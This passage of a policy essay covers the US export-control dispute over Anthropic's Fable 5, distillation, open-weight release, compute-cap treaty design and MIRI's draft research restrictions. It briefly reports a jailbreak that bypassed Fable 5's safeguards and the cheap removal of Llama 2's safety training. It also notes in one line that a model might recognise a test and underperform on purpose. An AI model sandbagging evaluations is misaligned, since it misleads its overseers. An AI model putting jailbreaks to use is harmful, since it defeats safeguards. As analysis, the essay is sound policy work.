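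The government's legal case was therefore strongest for the part of the order that affected research. The order restricted who could do the research, but it did not forbid Anthropic to train or study anything. Rozenshtein warned that it might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. An export control could slow research at a company with many foreign scientists more than a modest limit on computing power would.

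The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could also have relied on the exclusion for published software. This argument seems weak to me on the facts, because the public could use Fable 5 but nobody outside the company could copy it or pass it on. The exclusion would fit a model with downloadable weights much better.

### The two sides' reasons

The government acted on a report from Amazon, which invests heavily in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, said the method made a cyber weapon usable, according to Rozenshtein. On his account, the government asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and used export control only after the company refused. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model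 Mythos to some US companies* (2026) mentions a separate worry, that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

Anthropic replied that the government had shown it only a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It argued that every developer's safeguards have similar gaps, and that applying this standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It complained that the letter gave no details of the concern. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the process to be set out in law and based on technical evidence.

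Anthropic later tested its claim that this jailbreak gave attackers little they did not already have. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws that Amazon's report described Fable 5 finding. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models tested could do the same. These results support the claim, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer, and the results do not show what a better jailbreak might have unlocked.

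### A bargain

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It allowed more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence, and extended the same exemption to Anthropic's foreign staff. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Under the letter as written, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could go back to using Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, but still needed a licence for Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards.

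On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In a letter that Reuters obtained and The Indian Express (2026) quotes, Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models.

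By its own account, Anthropic promised designated officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that the officials could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic said it had already trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

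One government imposed this control on one company, and it ended in a bargain between them. No other state had agreed to a limit, so Anthropic's release could not have breached one. The company's new promises apply to releases and leave it free to decide what to train. But a developer that must show officials each major model before release may well consider their reaction when planning its research.

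No court ruled on the government's theory. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order but dropped the case after the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The November chip rule does not settle the question either, because renting out computing power is different from letting a Chinese customer query a model.

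### What can be taken back

The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the June order, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment that officials can track. A served model has something close to one, because every request passes through the developer's computers. Anthropic cut off access worldwide within hours. The developer can also add a filter, close an account or inspect past requests for signs of an attack. But once the model has explained how to exploit a flaw, the only remedy is to repair the flaw.

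Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall them, repair faults in the copies or see how they are used. Safeguards built into the model are also easy to remove. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues stripped the safety training from a Llama 2 model for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. Recipients still need enough computing power to run the model, and the largest models require a server with several expensive chips.

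A published method is as hard to recall as released weights, but it gives the recipient less. A reader who learns how to train a model with a tenth of the computation still needs data, chips and engineers to use it. However, a method can stay useful for much longer. A model may be out of date in a year, whereas laboratories can apply a good training method to every later model and combine it with other improvements. A well-funded state laboratory that already has the chips could therefore find a leaked method more useful than last year's best open model, though the weights would be far more useful to a small criminal group.

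### Distillation

Distillation makes the distinction between serving a model and releasing it less clear. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The developer never obtains the strong model's weights, but its own model gains some of the strong model's ability.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in January 2025 that it had used its R1 model to produce about 800,000 examples and trained smaller open models on them. One of these, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition. The same base model reached only 47 per cent when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, the method behind R1 itself.

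DeepSeek owned both the teacher and the student in that experiment, but the dispute is about developers who distil someone else's model without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per exchange, that would be 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about 900 times as many. Claude's answers could not have supplied a whole model's knowledge, but the R1 experiment suggests that a much smaller set of answers can greatly improve a particular skill.

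An essay in Harvard Law Review predicts that the American government will use distillation to defend its theory of access. If customers can extract a model's abilities by asking it questions, letting them ask is arguably releasing the technology. The essay replies that engineers can similarly work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The Commerce Department has also said that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

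The analogy works for ordinary customers, who ask a few questions and don't train models on the answers. It is less convincing for a company that opens thousands of false accounts to copy a skill. A rule could forbid large-scale collection of answers for training without treating every foreign customer as the recipient of an export. At present, such copying mostly breaks the developer's terms of use, and no treaty forbids it.

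### Is open release proliferation?

One argument for treating open release as proliferation is that it cannot be undone. A developer that posts weights makes them available to every government, company and criminal, including those it would refuse as customers. If the model can help someone attack a power grid, an unknown number of people can then use it for that purpose without filters or monitoring. Weapons treaties often forbid members to transfer a weapon "to any recipient whatsoever", and it would be strange to forbid giving a dangerous tool to one foreign army while allowing its release to all of them.

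Supporters of open models reply that most of those recipients are harmless and many do useful work. Independent researchers need weights to study how a model works inside, which they cannot do by sending it questions. Small companies and poorer countries can build on an open model without depending on a few American firms. The June order from Washington strengthened this argument, because companies and governments around the world lost access to Fable 5 overnight, while people running open models on their own computers were unaffected. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at their new dependence.

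Another argument for open release is that maintainers of widely used software can use a capable open model to find flaws before attackers do, including in code they are not allowed to send to an outside company. But attackers can use the same model in secret, and they may need only one important flaw that a defender has not fixed. Many organisations take months to install fixes. Early access, which Anthropic tried with Mythos 5, gives defenders a head start that an open release cannot.

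How much a release adds also depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open models matched the best closed ones after about three months on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated a lag of about a year. The US government's AI testing centre found a larger gap on some dangerous skills in September 2025, when the best American model it evaluated solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. DeepSeek's most secure model also complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

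A more recent, though much narrower, comparison comes from June 2026, when Anthropic found in tests that Kimi K2.7 and GPT-5.5 could both reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report. The best evidence that a new open release adds little danger is that another open model can already do the same thing. The Kimi result therefore matters more, because Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, while OpenAI can monitor its customers and cut them off.

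On this evidence, releasing weights proliferates a capability if the model can do serious harm that no downloadable model could do before. Most open releases would not meet that test, but one at the frontier of cyberattack skill probably would. However, a regulator that compared each model only with the one before it could approve ten releases that each added little but together spread a very large capability. The 2025 American rule had this weakness because its exemption for closed models depended on the best open model available anywhere. A Chinese laboratory could have weakened the rule by releasing a better open model.

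## Can a discovery defeat a limit without breaking its wording?

If a treaty caps the size of training runs, a laboratory that learns to train models with a tenth of the computation can obey the cap and still train the kind of model that the drafters wanted to prevent. International law would rarely treat this as a breach, so the drafters have to protect the limit through how they write it and how quickly they can change it.

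### Why drafters count computation

Drafters limit computation because a developer can calculate it before a training run starts, not because it measures danger well. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, to stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction if anyone builds such AI too soon. They would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but they concede that nobody can confidently predict this beforehand.

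The European Commission gives a similar reason in its guidelines on the AI Act. Computation combines a model's size and the amount of training data into one number that companies can estimate fairly easily, though the Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" for ability.

For today's language models, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the weights), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, the network uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, and it then needs about twice as much arithmetic to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.4 × 10¹²), or about 10²⁴ FLOP.

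For models that use only some of their weights at a time, the formula should count only the weights used for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the smaller number gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the figure that Scher and colleagues report. An inspector who counted all the weights would get 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly conclude that the model was far above the EU's threshold.

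The main thresholds differ by a factor of 100,000. The table includes an earlier draft treaty from Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft treaty | 10²¹ | Developers must show that they follow safety rules |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10²² | Training needs approval and monitoring |
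| MIRI draft treaty | 10²³ | Ban on further training of models older than the treaty |
| Both draft treaties | 10²⁴ | Ban on training; Miotti's draft also bans possession and use |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, with a duty to notify |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency duties |

The two draft treaties have the lowest limits because they aim to stop dangerous models from existing, whereas the laws mostly require companies to assess and report risks. Scher and colleagues set their ban slightly below the size of DeepSeek's V3 to allow for better methods.

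Sometimes a laboratory could get round a compute limit without a discovery. Miotti's draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so on a literal reading those operations don't count. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the total number of operations. But it limits each further training "run" on an old model to 10²³ FLOP, so a laboratory might claim that ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP were all lawful. The EU Act counts cumulative computation instead. Better drafting can fix faults like these, but it can't stop methods from improving.

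### How fast a fixed cap loses its effect

Suppose better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year. A capability that needs k times the cap today will need k/gᵗ times the cap after t years. It will fit under the cap after t = ln k / ln g years, when gᵗ = k.

The most familiar value of g, 3, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The study covered only pre-training, in models from 2012 to 2023. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about 6 for modern models but uses 3 in its own projection.

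The highest of these figures comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper measures how quickly the smallest amount of computation used to reach each level of test scores fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The weighted average of these trends was a 60-fold fall per year, and the median was 16-fold. The analysis includes post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's skills and behaviour. The author forecast only a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value would lie between 2 and 200.

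Epoch AI's newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives its author's personal guess of 10, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50.

| Yearly improvement (g) | Basis | Capability needing 10 times the cap | Capability needing 100 times the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 2025 estimate for modern models | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | Guess in the Epoch AI newsletter, all training | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
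| 60 | Upper estimate by MIRI, 2023–2025 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

None of these rates is reliable. The published estimates Epoch AI collected run from 1.1 to 300 a year. Developers often keep their training computation secret, and tests become too easy before anyone can use them to track a long trend. Some fitted lines rest on a handful of models, and one implied an improvement of 30,000 times a year. The 2024 study also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time, and a critic calculated that correcting this might make the growth rate up to nine times slower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), an independent check, used the length of the tasks that models can complete instead of ordinary test scores. It got a moderate rate of about 3.5, though a key part of the calculation relied on only two model families.

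Even the low estimates are fast compared with treaties, which often take years to negotiate and ratify. At a threefold annual rate, about two years after the drafters chose the number, a cap would allow models ten times beyond what they intended.

Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, by itself cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2. A similar invention could suddenly make it possible to stay under the cap while building a capability that used to need seven times as much computation as the cap allows, whereas steady progress would give some warning.

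### Gains that appear only at large scale

A cap might slow the research that undermines it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with older and newer methods and measured how much computation each needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half the computation at every size they tested. But the transformer needed about 8 times less computation than an older network design, the LSTM, at a low level of accuracy and 29 times less at a higher one, so its advantage grew with scale.

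They then extended the trends to about 10²² FLOP, the size of a typical notable model in 2023. Their reconstruction gives a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the transformer and from a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20 times.

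If this is right, a laboratory under a compute cap might not find a new method as important as the transformer, because the method's advantage would look unremarkable in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on computing power, including legal ones, could substantially slow progress in methods. A compute cap would then need less support from separate limits on research.

There are good reasons not to rely on this. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result for large models is extrapolated across several orders of magnitude. The study stops at 2023 and does not test better training data, which one argument described by Epoch AI says may account for most of the recent gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more computation each year.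 Under a cap, they would have a reason to look for methods that work well at smaller scales.

The level of the cap also matters, because only a cap much lower than 10²⁴ FLOP would probably keep efficiency gains from undermining it. That limit is nearly 80 times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated their total. Laboratories under the MIRI draft's ban could therefore still use every large-scale gain in the reconstruction and test new ideas at a scale where such gains appear.

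### Computation that the cap does not count

Developers can also improve a model's answers by having it work longer on each request, as reasoning models do by generating many intermediate steps before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation would, though such models cost much more to run. By that estimate, a reasoning model trained just under a computation cap could match an ordinary model trained with nearly ten times the permitted amount.

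A training threshold does not count the computation used to run a finished model. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, and running a finished model leaves them unchanged. Our 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one token. If its owner had it write seven trillion tokens, that would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as its training did, and none of it would count towards the threshold. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) accepts that governments might have to monitor how people run models. He adds that the problem may be limited, because if dangerous results take a great deal of computation at run time, only large data centres could produce them, and a treaty might already have those under inspection.

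Distillation from a stronger model leaves a similar gap. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with about 3 per cent of the training computation. Between 50 and 100 models were already above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and all of them could serve as teachers under a treaty that limits only new training. The MIRI draft partly closes this gap by allowing training runs above 10²² FLOP to use only approved methods, including methods of generating data, but this rule would not cover students trained with less computation.

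### Limits based on capability

A limit on what a model can do still tracks the danger closely when training becomes more efficient. Its drafters must first decide which abilities to test, because a model could stay below a limit on its overall score and still be exceptionally good at the one skill that worried them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 results from 179 models into a single scale of ability. The scale ranked most models sensibly, but it predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a programming test and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

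The rule also takes effect late. Even if tests during training give an early warning, the developer by then has a partly trained model that may already be dangerous.

A test can show that a model has an ability but cannot show that it lacks one. The testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, and someone else may later find a better way to use it. A model might also recognise the test and do badly on purpose. Even a well-designed test can miss a rare success. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of breaking into a certain kind of network on each attempt. Testers who let it try 100 times would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no success, but an attacker who let it try 10,000 times would almost certainly get in.

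### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to make this kind of judgment about GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. The company's policy on dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company had halted any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get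 the model's full cyber abilities.

OpenAI restricted research because of evidence about Astra's ability, before any customer had used the model. Under a compute threshold, the same rules would have applied to Astra as to any other model of its size. OpenAI acted more than three weeks before it made the designation, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. That approach is sensible because tests are weak. A treaty could likewise require a developer to stop when it can no longer show that a model is below the limit, rather than when somebody shows that it is above.

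Such a rule would need a standard of proof. No developer can rule out a hidden ability, so a strict standard would stop nearly all advanced work, while a loose one would let each laboratory decide when its own evidence was enough. In Astra's case OpenAI made every judgment itself, as companies do under the Seoul commitments. The Critical level set conditions on the work but did not forbid the model, and OpenAI began releasing it two days after the designation.

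### Is it a breach to stay under the cap?

Suppose two states have ratified a treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and they state in its preamble that they want to prevent AI that can shut down a power grid. A government laboratory in one of them then discovers how to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute. It uses 9 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model that would once have needed 9 × 10²⁴, and the model can shut down a power grid.

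The other state would argue that this is bad faith, contrary to Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, because the laboratory has built what the treaty exists to prevent. The International Law Commission supported part of this argument in 1966, while drafting the convention. It decided against an express ban on acts meant to frustrate a treaty's object and purpose because it thought the duty of good faith already implied one. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had deprived a friendship treaty with Nicaragua of its object and purpose by attacking Nicaraguan territory and imposing a trade embargo.

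The laboratory's government would rely on the text of the treaty, which bans runs above a certain size. This run was smaller. In a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras, the same court said that good faith is "not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist". The treaty's purpose might settle the meaning of an unclear phrase, but 10²⁴ has only one meaning. The parties also knew that methods improve. Miotti's draft states that dangerous AI will need less computation over time. If negotiators know this and still agree on a fixed number, they have accepted the risk or left it to a later review.

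Naval history suggests that states do not consider a limit breached when its purpose is defeated but its wording is kept. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships but not the number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons. The naval powers then built cruisers up to that size. They did not treat one another's cruisers as a breach, and in 1930 they negotiated a new treaty that limited cruisers as well.

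The reply based on the text is the stronger argument, and the laboratory's government would probably win. Its case would be weaker if it had split one large run into several on paper, or had hidden the discovery while blocking a proposal to lower the cap, because the complaint would then be about deception as well as an efficient method.

A treaty can also make its purpose binding. Article I of the MIRI draft forbids "activities that materially advance toward ASI [artificial superintelligence] as described in this Agreement". The first part could cover an efficient model below the cap. But a government could argue from the last five words that only the activities listed in later articles count. Drafters who wanted the broader ban would have to remove those words.

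Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, the lighter duty not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose, would not help against this laboratory. It applies only before the treaty is in force for a state, whether the state has only signed or has already agreed to be bound. A signatory can end the duty by making clear that it will not join, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, although it accepts much of it as customary law.

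Article 18 matters more when a state rushes to train a model before a cap takes effect. A signatory that trained one enormous model in that period could argue that every other signatory was free to do the same. If it then posted the weights online, the other states would have a much stronger case against it, because a later cap couldn't reverse the release.

Under a political commitment, a government that felt cheated could protest or drop its own promise without first proving that the wording had been broken.

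### Adjustable caps, combined triggers and limits on research

The simplest remedy is to lower the cap as methods improve. If they improve threefold a year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. Miotti's draft provides for a review at least once a year. In a year without a review, progress would weaken a fixed cap by a factor of 3 at the slow rate and 60 at the fast one, so yearly reviews may be far too infrequent.

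The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lasts thirty days, during which methods would improve by about 9 per cent at the slow rate and 40 per cent at the fast one. After that, the United States and China would both have to approve it. This procedure is quick enough for most discoveries, but it gives each of the two leading powers a veto, and a state that had just found a valuable method would have the most to gain from keeping the old threshold.

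Lowering a cap can also make existing models unlawful. Miotti's draft bans possession and use above the threshold, so each reduction would require states to give up models they had trained legally. The MIRI draft limits training instead, which avoids this problem but leaves older models in use. The cap also cannot keep falling forever. Barnett points out that limits on computation would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

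Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The MIRI cap is meant to mark a fixed level of danger, so it has to fall as methods improve. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is meant to identify models that match the most advanced ones, so the Commission might have grounds to raise it as leading developers train larger models, even though better methods are a reason to lower it.

Combining a compute threshold with a capability test corrects some of the errors of using a threshold alone. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. A company above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable and should not be classed as a systemic risk. Miotti's draft also bans human-level AI at any amount of computation, but defines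 it only as human-level performance on "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", a definition that rival governments could dispute for years.

The MIRI draft combines the two measures more usefully for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors choose which runs to monitor by the amount of computation, and the technical body can pause a run that shows signs of worrying abilities. Computation works well as the first measure because a developer knows it in advance, and a wrong estimate leads only to unnecessary monitoring. The tests then need to cover relatively few models. A dangerous model that needed less than 10²² FLOP would still go unmonitored, though that threshold is low enough that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full speed could reach it in about a week.

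The remaining option is to restrict research that makes training more efficient. Barnett thinks governments would need some such restriction to hold back AI for more than a few months, and the MIRI draft contains one. The case for it is strongest if the high estimates of progress are right and laboratories can make the important discoveries with small experiments. If the largest gains depend on scale, a low cap could achieve much of the same effect while interfering less with science. A ban aimed only at algorithms would miss improvements in training data, so its drafters would have to decide whether collecting better data, such as textbooks, counts as forbidden research.

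## What would an agreement that limits AI research say?

The most detailed proposal so far is Article VIII of the draft agreement that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 and have since revised. It would bind states, beginning with the United States and China, and require them to control research in companies, universities and government laboratories. Other proposals are narrower, and most would leave scientists free to look for better training methods.

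### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII covers only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. In the November 2025 text, this restricted research includes five categories:

1. Better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation it needs.
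2. Methods of training on scattered computers that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored data centres, and methods designed to evade the computation thresholds.
3. Approaches to AI other than machine learning, the family of techniques in which programs learn from data.
4. Advances in making AI chips or their components.
5. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The drafters included the third category because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to invent methods it did not cover. The revised text applies the whole article to every approach to AI instead of listing the other approaches separately, so it has only four categories. Under the older wording, a small academic project on programs that reason by formal logic might have been covered simply because it was not machine learning. Under the revised text, it is covered only if it would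 materially advance work towards superintelligence.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, climate modelling or robots for a specific task, stays unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities. A hospital could develop a better program for reading scans, but if its engineers found that their method also improved chatbots, the exemption would not cover that finding.

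The version of *Article VIII* on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to a book by two leaders of MIRI, is much broader. It covers any improvement to frontier methods, large or small, that would make AI more capable or more efficient to develop, deploy or use, and it has no exemption for applied research. It keeps the article numbers and all five categories from MIRI's report, but the supervising body is named the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) instead of the Coalition Technical Body (CTB).

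### Controlled and banned research

Under Article VIII, a Research Controls division within the technical body classifies each activity as controlled or banned (the revised text says "prohibited"). Controlled research is allowed, but states must monitor it and open it to the division for review. States must not conduct banned research themselves, and they must "prohibit and prevent" it within their jurisdiction. The Biological Weapons Convention uses the same words, so lawyers could have the same argument over whether a state must succeed in preventing banned research or only do its best.

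Article VIII does not say which categories of research the division should ban. Until the division decides, a state can breach the duty to monitor, but the article does not forbid any kind of research. Governments would presumably want to negotiate a first classification before ratifying.

States must also not "assist, encourage, or share" banned research. The draft gives funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing and supplying chips as examples. This rule would close the gap that existing export controls leave for published methods, but it binds only states. Teaching a banned method at a military academy would be the state's own act, but teaching it at a private university normally would not. The draft expressly requires states to stop private people from conducting banned research, but not from teaching or publishing it. The drafters probably meant to cover private teaching and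 publishing too. A government could argue that Article I's ban on permitting dangerous activities already covers them, though plainer wording would avoid the argument.

Every member state sends a representative to the Research Controls division, which interprets the categories, answers researchers' questions and can change the categories' boundaries. Changes follow the same procedure as changes to the computation thresholds, which allows emergency changes lasting thirty days. A laboratory could therefore have to stop a previously lawful experiment at short notice, then be allowed to resume it a month later if the United States or China refused to extend the change.

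### Domestic duties and accidental discoveries

Article IX requires each state to create or empower an agency to enforce the research rules at home. The agency keeps in touch with scientists who work near the restricted fields, so that they know where the boundaries are. It also imposes penalties in proportion to the offence. A note to *Article IX*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that states might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

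The web version has a drafting fault here. It directs the agency to deter people from conducting "Restricted Research", which includes controlled research that Article VIII allows under monitoring. Read literally, this could expose a scientist who followed every monitoring rule to a penalty. The drafters could fix this by referring only to banned research and to failures to comply with monitoring.

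Article IX would also require the domestic agency to set up a secure system for reporting and containing inadvertent discoveries. A fair ban has to give scientists a lawful way to handle a forbidden result. The agency would receive each report, keep its details from spreading and share it with the Research Controls division.

That last step is a problem because the division includes a representative of every member. If an American laboratory accidentally found a way to train models for a hundredth of the cost, the US government would have to tell a body that includes China. A government might prefer to keep such a discovery secret. The scientists might also keep quiet if they feared that the agency would treat an accident as an offence. A workable version would need to protect people who report promptly, and would probably tell the division what kind of discovery they had made but not the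 full method.

Article IX also provides for interviews with researchers and for auditors inside high-risk organisations. The web version would track the employment and whereabouts of people who used to do restricted research, but the current report no longer mentions whereabouts.

### Three projects under the draft

The first project, from the earlier examples, cuts training computation tenfold. It clearly falls within the first category because a saving of nine-tenths is dramatic, so the division would only have to decide whether to control the work or ban it. A saving of 5 per cent is harder to classify. It isn't dramatic, so a laboratory could reasonably treat it as unrestricted, but 45 such savings in a row would also cut the computation tenfold. MIRI's report does not explain whether to judge improvements separately or together.

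The second project is a study in interpretability, the field that examines a network's inner workings to find out why it gives the answers it does. Suppose a team looking for signs of deception notices that one part of a model interferes with its arithmetic. A small change to the training fixes this and makes the model much better at mathematics. Article VIII applies according to what the research would do, whatever the scientists' motive, and has no exemption for safety research. Nobody could have predicted the gain when the study began, so the study probably starts outside the article. After the result, someone must decide whether the gain is significant and whether it moves general ability towards superintelligence. Further experiments to develop the change would be deliberate and much harder to defend.

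The third project is a new chip. A faster processor for AI data centres fits the draft's wording, which does not require a large improvement. The designer could still argue from the opening sentence that a small gain does not materially advance anything. It is less clear whether the draft covers chips for phones and games, since many of them can run AI. The draft leaves a precise definition of "AI chips" to an annex that nobody has written. A chip with a new lock that helped inspectors but added no speed would fall outside the category.

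| Project | MIRI's report | Web version |
|---|---|---|
| Method that cuts training computation tenfold | Restricted; a ruling decides whether it is banned | Restricted; a ruling decides whether it is banned |
| Method that saves 5 per cent | Probably unrestricted alone; a ruling needed on repeated savings | Restricted |
| Interpretability study that improves performance | Depends on a ruling about the size and kind of gain | Restricted once it yields a better method |
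| Faster chip for AI data centres | Restricted on the plain wording | Restricted |
| Faster chip for phones or games | Depends on the definition of an AI chip | Depends on the definition of an AI chip |

### Narrower designs

Miotti's 2023 draft treaty would allow the first project. It defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance that makes AI more capable or cheaper to develop, but it does not forbid such advances. Its members would instead lower the compute cap in response. Developers would have to share "insights about dangerous capabilities", so the laboratory might have to report its method, but it could finish the experiments and publish them. States would also need tested emergency plans for stopping a training run before it crossed the cap or immediately afterwards. This design protects scientific freedom, but the cap would always lag behind algorithmic improvements.

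Employees of AI companies made a much less definite proposal in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

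Fortune (2026) fairly calls the letter's language careful and slightly vague. The letter sets no threshold and names no forbidden experiment, and its signatories did not promise to slow down. A company whose staff signed it could double its automated research the next day without contradicting it. The signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, because they believe the world lacks them now. In a supporting statement, reproduced in the blogger Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI predicts that AI may at some point accelerate so much that the world will have to pace it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a similar reason on a podcast quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), saying that society may need time to "harden around some of these new capability levels".

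In September 2026, the lead legislators behind three American state AI safety laws urged AI companies to agree on a pace of development among themselves, without waiting for governments (New York State Assembly, 2026). The agreement would last until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for more capable systems. Such a deal could restrain research quickly, but it would not bind a company that stayed out. Competitors who agree to limit what they develop also risk breaking antitrust law, so the companies would probably need the government's permission anyway.

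The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to turn "pacing" into a policy. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to spreading existing AI more widely, making models safer, or protecting society from new dangers.

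Suppose a company reached the threshold when half of its research computing went to experiments that no person had designed. A company at 60 per cent would have to consider moving a sixth of the computing used for those experiments to other work, such as serving customers or testing safeguards. The experiments would remain legal, and AI could still improve much faster than it does today, as IFP expects.

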